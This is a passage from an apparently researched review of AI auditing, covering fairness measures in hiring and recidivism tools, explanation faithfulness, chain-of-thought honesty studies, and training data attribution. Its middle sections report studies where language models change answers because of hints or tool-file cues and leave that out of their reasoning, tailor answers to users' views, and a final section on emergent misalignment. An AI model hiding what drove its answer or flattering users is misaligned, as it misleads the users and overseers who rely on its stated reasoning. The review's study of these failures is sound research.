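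*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the job advertisement instead. Advertisements written in assertive language lowered six models' scores for women, and those with coded signs of exclusion lowered the models' scores for non-White candidates. The main cause appeared to be an explicit label of the candidate's group, which an ordinary résumé would not contain.

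These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different models on different tasks. A model may select more women for interview and still suggest lower salaries for them. An employer therefore can't rely on a general finding that LLMs favour one group or another. It needs to test its own model, with its own prompt and advertisements, on the decision it actually makes.

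Equal treatment also isn't enough if the system chooses badly. A screener that tossed a coin would have the same selection rate and error rates for every group, but it would be useless. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested competence as well. The researchers took 186 job advertisements, wrote résumés that met the requirements, and then added or removed qualifications so that one candidate in each pair was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many other models scored below 95%. When the candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of calling it a tie. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that even LLMs that were good at judging competence could change their decisions when only the presentation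 of a résumé changed, so a candidate could lose an interview for reasons unrelated to race, sex or ability. Simple keyword matching changed its decision in only about 4% to 5% of cases, though it was worse at judging candidates than the best LLM.

### The case for each measure

Calibration, the measure closest to Northpointe's position, matters most when somebody acts on the score itself. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and 45% for another, a judge who treated a 7 the same way for both would be making a mistake. Northpointe's defence holds up fairly well for race, but COMPAS had roughly this problem with sex, overstating the risk for women relative to men. In ProPublica's data, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48% of the women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

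Calibration is also too easy to satisfy. If a bank used a district's average default rate as its prediction for every borrower there, its probabilities could be perfectly calibrated even though it had ignored every difference between careful and reckless borrowers.

Requiring equal error rates focuses an audit on the people harmed by the system's mistakes. Chouldechova shows how a difference in error rates leads to a difference in punishment. Suppose a court added six months to the sentence of everyone flagged by COMPAS. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 1.3 months more than white defendants. If a flag instead brought help, such as support in finding work after release, the false negative rate would matter more, because people the system wrongly failed to flag would miss that help.

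When base rates differ, however, equalising the error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group, so two defendants with the same estimated risk could receive different treatment because of their race. In many settings that would be hard to defend in court. A developer could also equalise the rates by raising them for the group that the system serves better, which would help neither group.

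Equal selection requires the system to choose the same share of each group. It is the easiest measure to check because it needs no outcome data, and it makes sense when nobody trusts the recorded outcomes or when the law requires it. The four-fifths rule in US employment guidance is a looser version. But if the groups' true base rates differ, even a perfect predictor fails, and Chouldechova finds equal selection hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. A system can also pass by choosing the best candidates from one group and random ones from another.

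Individual fairness asks whether a system treats similar people similarly, which is close to what many people mean by fairness, but somebody has to define "similar". Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to set their own criteria for a credit-rating system. Participants could combine existing measures or invent new ones. One proposed checking how often the system correctly recognised good borrowers among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. Others set rules for the process, such as not letting sex contribute to the score. The study shows that people can define measures an auditor could calculate, and that these may not match the standard ones, though the sample is too small to show what the public wants.

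Causal criteria require that the output would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. The paired résumés test this directly. Only the name differs, so a difference in output is strong evidence of unequal treatment. But the auditor must decide what should change along with the name. If a woman's résumé describes her as a "people manager" because her employer kept her out of technical posts, changing only the name leaves that disadvantage in place, but changing the description too might remove real differences in experience.

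An auditor can report several measures at once, most usefully by publishing the full confusion matrix for each group, as ProPublica did, so that readers can calculate whichever rates they care about. For the verdict, the auditor should choose a measure before seeing the results, based on who gets hurt by a mistake. For decisions that impose a burden, such as a welfare investigation or detention, that measure is usually the false positive rate, with a check that a given score means about the same thing for each group. For hiring, paired tests and selection rates are more practical, and New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

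No measure of the gap between groups can show that a system should exist. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, objected that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would have applied even if the pilot had found no bias.

### Studies that would help

Researchers could estimate the effects of choosing each fairness measure, but those estimates wouldn't settle whose mistakes matter most. A public agency could have a model and its caseworkers assess the same few thousand applications. Investigators could then check every application that either had flagged and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which ones the model or the caseworkers had flagged. This would give estimates of every error rate for both the model and the caseworkers it might replace. The agency could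 use them to calculate how many needless investigations and missed cases would result from equalising each measure. Researchers could show these figures to a few hundred applicants and taxpayers, ask which trade-off they preferred, and repeat the question later to see whether the answers were stable.

For hiring, the most useful next study would test the same LLMs on the same résumés while varying the prompt, the company details, the cues to race and sex, and the decision requested. Since an LLM can answer thousands of requests cheaply, one team could find out which of these differences explains the conflicting results. The study should include current models and the commercial products that employers buy, disguise the tests, and deliberately introduce gaps of known size.

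Employers would have to supply the missing outcomes. A large company could interview a random sample of the applicants its software had rejected, hire those who did well, and compare their job performance with that of the other recruits. This would show whether the software rejects good candidates from some groups more often than from others, which no test with invented résumés can do.

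## Do explanations report what drove the output?

A paired résumé test can show that changing a name altered a hiring decision, but it can't show why the software rejected a particular applicant. That requires an explanation, which should be checked for faithfulness (whether it reports what actually drove the output) and usefulness (whether it helps its reader make a better decision). An explanation can have either quality without the other. A faithful list of 56 contributions to the output may overwhelm a busy doctor, while an unfaithful explanation may still lead the doctor to ask about asthma.

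### Heat maps of a model that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of a picture mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the maps. A map that describes what the model has learned should change when this is done, and some did. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same even when none of the learned weights were left. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

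The researchers also trained models on pictures with shuffled labels. These models memorised their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible reason.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended the methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showing that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test because it changes completely every time. They also pointed out that if the lower layers of a network ignore the grass in a photograph, a faithful map should ignore it too, whatever happens to the layers above. When they covered parts of pictures to see which affected the output, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effects better than some methods that had passed the test.

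The sanity check is a poor way to rank saliency methods because noise also passes it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) therefore makes only a modest claim in its title. But the objection about lower layers does not apply to a map that stays the same when every layer is random, and such a map is unsuitable for finding faults in a particular model.

### Methods that disagree, and models built to mislead

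An auditor who tries several explanation methods may get conflicting explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make data scientists' work easier, but methods that agree can still be wrong about what drove the output.

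Some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as salary and tax paid, one model may rely on salary and an equally accurate one on tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, the order of two equally important inputs reversed about half the time. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore tell an applicant one month that salary mattered most and another applicant the next month that tax did, even though nothing about borrowers had changed.

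All this assumes that the developer is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can build a model that decides purely by race or sex while both methods attribute most of its decisions to a harmless feature.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Applicants often want to know what would happen if something about them changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods may be useless for answering this. The result covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average output for a background group. It is linear if, in a purely additive model, each input's share depends only on that input.

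An invented example with one input shows the difficulty. An applicant earns £30,000, and the background group consists of two people, who earn £10,000 and £50,000:

| Income | Risk of default, model A | Risk of default, model B |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 35% | 35% |
| £29,000 | 31% | 29% |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 30% | 30% |
| £31,000 | 29% | 31% |
| £50,000 | 5% | 5% |

The background average is 20% under both models, so SHAP attributes 10 percentage points to income in each. But an extra £1,000 of income would lower the applicant's risk under model A and raise it under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever a model does near the applicant, someone can change its behaviour further away to give the attribution any chosen value.

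Suppose a user looks at the attribution and says whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Let *a* be the chance of being right when it rises and *b* the chance when it falls, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

a + b ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves this, with 50% for each. So does always answering "rises", with 100% and 0%.

The theorem applies only if the input varies continuously, the background group includes values outside the range in question, and the family of models is flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant and far away. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP gives the right answer for them. Because the theorem concerns guarantees, SHAP may still work well on most models people actually build.

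The researchers trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in the output with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but were no better than guessing on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

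SHAP's arithmetic is still correct. It divides up the difference between one person and a background group, and reading the result as advice is a mistake. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A lender following it would at least have to name the background group used for the applicant above.

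Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is to change the input and run the model again. If the output cannot change faster than a rate L, then n random trials within a range δ will detect a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five trials give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs have to change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs, which is still practical for a credit score. The remedy is consistent with Shen's argument for black-box testing, and it suits the counterfactual explanations that the EU Court of Justice came close to endorsing. A company that derived those explanations from SHAP values could unintentionally mislead its customers.

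### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

To test whether an LLM's written reasoning reports what drove its answer, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer 10,276 times. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from different ways of judging the same reasoning. The last column comes from a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't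 Say* (2026), and gives the share of cases where words about the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user:

| Model | Hint acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint acknowledged, judged by keywords and three other LLMs | In the reasoning but not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
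| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

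DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 75% in the other. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The standard made a large difference for the professor hint. Claude Sonnet 4 put the overall rate at 54% and the keyword method at 97%, because a model can mention the professor without admitting that it relied on him. So a single percentage for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning means little without the hints and marking scheme used to produce it.

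The last column matters more to ordinary users, who may never open the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B often acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but never in its answer.

Many LLMs now work as agents that read emails and files, so a cue may reach them indirectly. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including much newer ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model signs of a user's preferences, such as political ones, and then asked about, for example, a county vote on resettling refugees. The signs were worded identically whether they appeared in the user's message or in a file returned by a software tool.

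They then calculated the share of all answers that took the user's side without the reasoning stating that the model had decided to tailor its answer. If half of all answers take the user's side and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, this share is 20%. The share was higher for the tool than for the message in all 15 models. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for Gemma 4-E4B to 21 for Qwen 3.5-27B, and was 6 for GLM 5.2 and 17 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

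Some of these answers may have matched the user's side by coincidence, since there were only two sides. A model that ignored the file would then appear to be hiding the file's influence. Gema and colleagues kept only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduced this problem but could not remove it. *CRoS* (2026), which trains models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter test. It takes open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint toward a wrong answer that the model is unlikely to reach by chance.

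Gema and colleagues also asked another LLM, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot tailored answers. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73 when it could read everything. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised its AUC by at most 0.02 for cues in the user's message, and by no detectable amount for cues from the tool.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend written reasoning against this kind of test. They argue that any short account leaves things out, and that this does not make it false. When they ran small models repeatedly, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems, because a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would also reach 89% in 16 independent attempts, and a user normally sees one. Their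 distinction between incomplete and false accounts is fair, but it does not help an applicant whose explanation omits the deciding factor.

### Checking by intervention

Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which here means changing the reasoning and measuring how the answer changes. Suppose a model picks option C 10% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one. A researcher takes the reasoning the model wrote with the hint, attaches it to the question without the hint, and finds that the model now picks C 50% of the time. Then 40 points of the 60-point effect passed through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that even reasoning that omitted the hint carried part of the hint's effect, so it was not simply a justification added after the answer was settled.

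*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that their written reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to solve the problem. An auditor should therefore trust the written steps of a hard calculation more than those of an easy judgement about a job applicant.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal components, as a team at Anthropic did when it swapped Texas for California. In the same work, the team traced how a model added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, a correct method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

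An intervention is a good check because it can show that an explanation is wrong. If the components for Texas had been active without affecting the answer, replacing them would have changed nothing. A changed answer shows that a component matters, but it doesn't rule out other influences, and a large enough change to almost any part of a network may disturb its output. Careful researchers therefore predict the new answer in advance and compare the result with the effect of equally large changes to unrelated components.

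### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the simplest case, a model that needs no separate explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model's predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula. The model used either two inputs or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

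People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely, although the model was more accurate than they were. The last apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct the error.

The later experiments suggest that the formula took up attention people would otherwise have given to the apartment. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the apartments were unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected the mistakes better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. The junior doctors in the abdominal pain trial also had to commit to a diagnosis first. A hospital can require this of its staff whatever software it buys.

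These were members of the public with no stake in the price. Among doctors, explanations have usually added little to the AI's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps, though the gain from the heat maps could have been chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations brought no detectable further gain. They did raise trust, which O'Neill warned against pursuing for its own sake. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations had a small benefit. Average accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to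 82.7%, although 34 improved and 20 got worse.

The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

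However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 16 of the 20 cases rather than 15, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had more accurate advice. The results still favoured the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect.

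They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but their own figures hardly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. With the list of five diagnoses, radiologists adopted a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. This is worrying because a list should encourage doctors to consider alternatives, but GPT-4 was wrong in only a few cases, and those cases differed between formats.

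### Planted reasons and better trials

Disputes about faithfulness persist because nobody knows the true reasons for most models' outputs. Researchers can, however, create models whose reasons they do know. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes tests on artificial data designed so that a model should use a known reason. It warns that the model may not have learned that reason, so researchers should at least check its accuracy.

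A public collection of several hundred such models would allow a fair comparison. Some would rely on a planted cue, such as a watermark on an X-ray or a preference hidden in an email, and others would have seen the cue without learning to use it. The builders would confirm each reason by removing the cue and rerunning the model. Teams would then apply heat maps, SHAP, written reasoning and internal tracing without knowing which models were which. Each method would get separate scores for the planted reasons it found and for its false alarms, with simple rerunning as the baseline. The collection should include some models built to mislead, because a method that works only on honest developers' models has limited use for a regulator.

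A test of whether explanations are useful should measure the quality of people's decisions, separately for right and wrong advice. Everyone should get the same advice, with either no explanation, a real one or a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this sort, in which researchers secretly shuffled the explanations for ten insulin doses. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

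Such trials would have to be larger than the existing ones. Researchers need about 290 pieces of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in how often doctors reject wrong advice. If each doctor reviews 20 cases and the system is wrong in 4 of them, that takes at least 73 doctors per group, whereas Spitzer and colleagues had about 25. More doctors are needed if some are generally more sceptical than others.

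## Can a system's behaviour be traced to its training data?

The explanations tested so far link an output to its input or to the model's internal workings. Training data attribution instead estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. Its supporters think that an auditor who finds a fault should look for the data that caused it, because this may show how to repair the fault and who is responsible. Others reply that this is infeasible for models trained on trillions of words, and unnecessary if the model's behaviour is tested well.

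Tracing is clearly feasible for small systems. The lender with 230 training records could retrain its model 230 times, leaving out a different borrower each time, and see whose absence changes a refused applicant's score. Tracing can also be necessary, because tests on the hospitals' own records could not expose the asthma rule. The dispute is therefore mainly about LLMs.

### Influence functions

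Retraining without an example is the reference standard for attribution, because it shows directly what the model would have done if everything except that example had been the same. It is also hopelessly expensive for an LLM, which would need a new training run for each of perhaps billions of documents. Influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score as

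influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation, θ stands for the trained model's weights, and L is the loss, a measure of error. Reading from the right:

- The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how much the loss on the training example would change if each weight rose slightly. It shows in which direction the example pulled the weights.
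- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull into a movement, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it is steep.
- The other gradient, ∇L(z′, θ), turns that movement into a change in the loss on z′. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied item by item and added up.

Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the loss on z′ if the developer removed z. A positive score means that z helped.

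The simplest possible model is a single number, θ. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each example z is ½(z − θ)². The value of θ with the lowest average loss is the mean, 4. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. Removing the 10, one of four examples, should therefore move θ by about −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 would give their mean, 2.

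The approximation understates the change because it assumes that the mean keeps falling at its initial rate as the 10 is removed. If the 10 counts with weight w, the mean is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). As w is lowered, the mean falls at a rate of 1.5 at w = 1 and 2.67 at w = 0. The error is smaller when each example has less effect on the result. With 1,000 numbers, the formula would understate the change by only 0.1%.

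The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop before that, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of weights, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a model with billions of weights. Most later methods approximate the Hessian or avoid using it.

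### How well predictions match retraining

To check a method, researchers usually remove a random 1% or so of the training data, retrain, and record how an output changes. After repeating this for many random subsets, they calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the method put the changes in the right order, and 0 is no better than chance. Retraining this often takes a lot of computing, even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its attributions by retraining.

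*Datamodels* (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers on random subsets of the data, then used regression to predict each output from which examples were present. This required the repeated retraining that other researchers wanted to avoid. *TRAK* (2023) needed far fewer trained models because it worked with compressed gradients. The same year, a team led by Roger Grosse applied influence functions to LLMs with up to 52 billion weights, using an approximation called EK-FAC that handles the Hessian one layer at a time. The most influential texts tended to share ideas with the output in the larger models, but mostly words in the smaller ones. The team could not confirm this by retraining its largest models.

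*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that avoids the Hessian. The method gives every training example a weight of 1, then works backwards through each update of the training run to calculate how the final output would respond to a small change in each weight. This slope is exact, but MAGIC still extends it in a straight line, so it would also predict 2.5 in the example above. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned LLM with 2 billion parameters. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance on the LLM. MAGIC's scores fell when more data was removed, as the straight-line assumption would suggest.

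Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, confirmed MAGIC's lead by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small early LLM, 400 times:

| Method | How it estimates influence | Match with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through every training update | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final model and an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
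| TrackStar | Uses the final model and compressed gradients, to suit large datasets | 0.18 |

For each output an auditor wants to trace, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by tracing combinations of outputs together. With a tenth of the usual number of backward passes, its best method scored 0.34 on an image classifier and 0.39 on a small language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for the full calculation. MAGIC also needs the model's intermediate states from training. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights, so outsiders can trace only the fine-tuning they do themselves.

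The high scores come mostly from fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on a model with 86 million weights that they trained from scratch, partly on arithmetic. The numbers grew so large over 30,518 updates that 45% of the scores overflowed. After the researchers capped them, the match with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. The match was 0.86 to 0.99 on stretches of 100 updates in a somewhat larger model.

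Even accurate rankings applied only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations below 0.1. An auditor who blames a particular document may therefore be describing a chance effect of the order in which the model saw its data. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy shapes the values of LLMs, repeated each analysis with five seeds to guard against this. Broad categories of data were more stable, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts repeatedly supplying more than their share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

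On very short training runs, a method called AdamW-influence can match MAGIC's accuracy in less time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, removed single passages from a training run of only 16 updates and compared the effects with several methods' predictions. On GPT-2, AdamW-influence, which follows each passage's effect through the later updates, reached a correlation of 0.845 with retraining, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that accurate predictions need not take vastly more computation than training if the training process is stable in a certain sense, but the experiments so far cover only a tiny model.

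As sceptics argue, the behaviour of an LLM trained from scratch cannot yet be traced to an individual document. Tracing does work for fine-tuning, where the best method predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly.

### Causing an output or resembling it

Finding training text that looks like an output is much easier. OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). An index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so the program can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary. In about 4.5 seconds, it finds the longest passages that the output shares with the data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for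 each.

A user who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can open the web pages that contain the same words and judge whether they are reliable. But the developers warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the output. In one of their examples, a model solved a competition maths problem by calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found the same calculation, word for word, in the training data. The model may have copied it, but it would have written the same thing if it had learned the method.

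A tool that looks for exact matches can also miss real copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code made OLMoTrace break the longer passages into short, common fragments and stop ranking the true source first.

Attribution methods can do worse than a word search at tracing what a model learned to its training data, even when the source is known. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model with 4 billion weights invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, which it could have learned only from documents the researchers had written. The attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when one document taught each fact, but found less than 10% of the right documents when 50 did.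 A standard word search did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues blame part of the failure on averaging, since only a few words in each document state the fact. When they counted only the highest-scoring words and changed the measure of loss, several methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents. Repetition is a deeper problem for any method that estimates what would happen without one document. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though together they are the whole cause.

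Real facts are harder to trace than invented ones. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, such as Paris and France. They looked at facts that only the first model had learned. Among the ten sentences ranked most influential by K-FAC, a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one half of the fact and 19% mentioned both. A sentence that mentions only Paris may well have helped the model, but it would be unconvincing as the source of a claim about France.

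Attribution methods can give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. An auditor should therefore choose the method in advance and test at least some of its predictions by retraining the model.

### What outsiders can find out about the data

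Anyone can search the training data of a fully open model such as OLMo. For most other models, outsiders have to infer what the data contained. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was included, using the fact that models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. If a model assigns a surprisingly high probability to an obscure article, that article may have been in its training data.

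It is hard to know how predictable the article would have been to a model that had never seen it. A formulaic press release, for example, is easy to predict either way. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports that several such tests, run on models whose training data is public, barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason is that a model may see each text only once among a vast number of others. Some earlier tests did better because researchers had compared articles written before the model's training with articles written afterwards, so a test could succeed by recognising when an article was written.

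Word-for-word reproduction of a long, distinctive passage is much stronger evidence that the passage was in the training data. However, a model's failure to reproduce a text does not show that the developer left it out. Publishers can also plant evidence in advance. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random and hides it in its web pages. If a model later gives that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of this happening without the string in the training data is 1 in 1,000. The newspaper needs access to the model's probabilities, though, and the test fails if the developer's software removes the string while cleaning the data.

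Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and state whether they licensed data, used their customers' data or used text generated by other models. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they collected data from, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies.

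A newspaper could learn from the summary whether its site was a major source, but not which articles the developer used, and a small site may not appear at all. The template is also vague about quantity, with one size band for text running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The summary may lead an auditor to suspect, for instance, that a model learned its medicine from discussion forums, but it cannot show whether the data represent a particular group of patients in any of the senses discussed earlier.

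Leading developers have volunteered little more than this. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the training data only broadly, as public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, gave major developers an average of 40 points out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before, and listed training data among the subjects they were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, which shows that developers are technically able to disclose much more than most do.

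### Does changing the data repair the fault?

The practical case for tracing depends on whether developers can use the result. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on a strange fault called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one subject starts giving harmful answers about others. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again:

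| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with least influence | Almost 55% |

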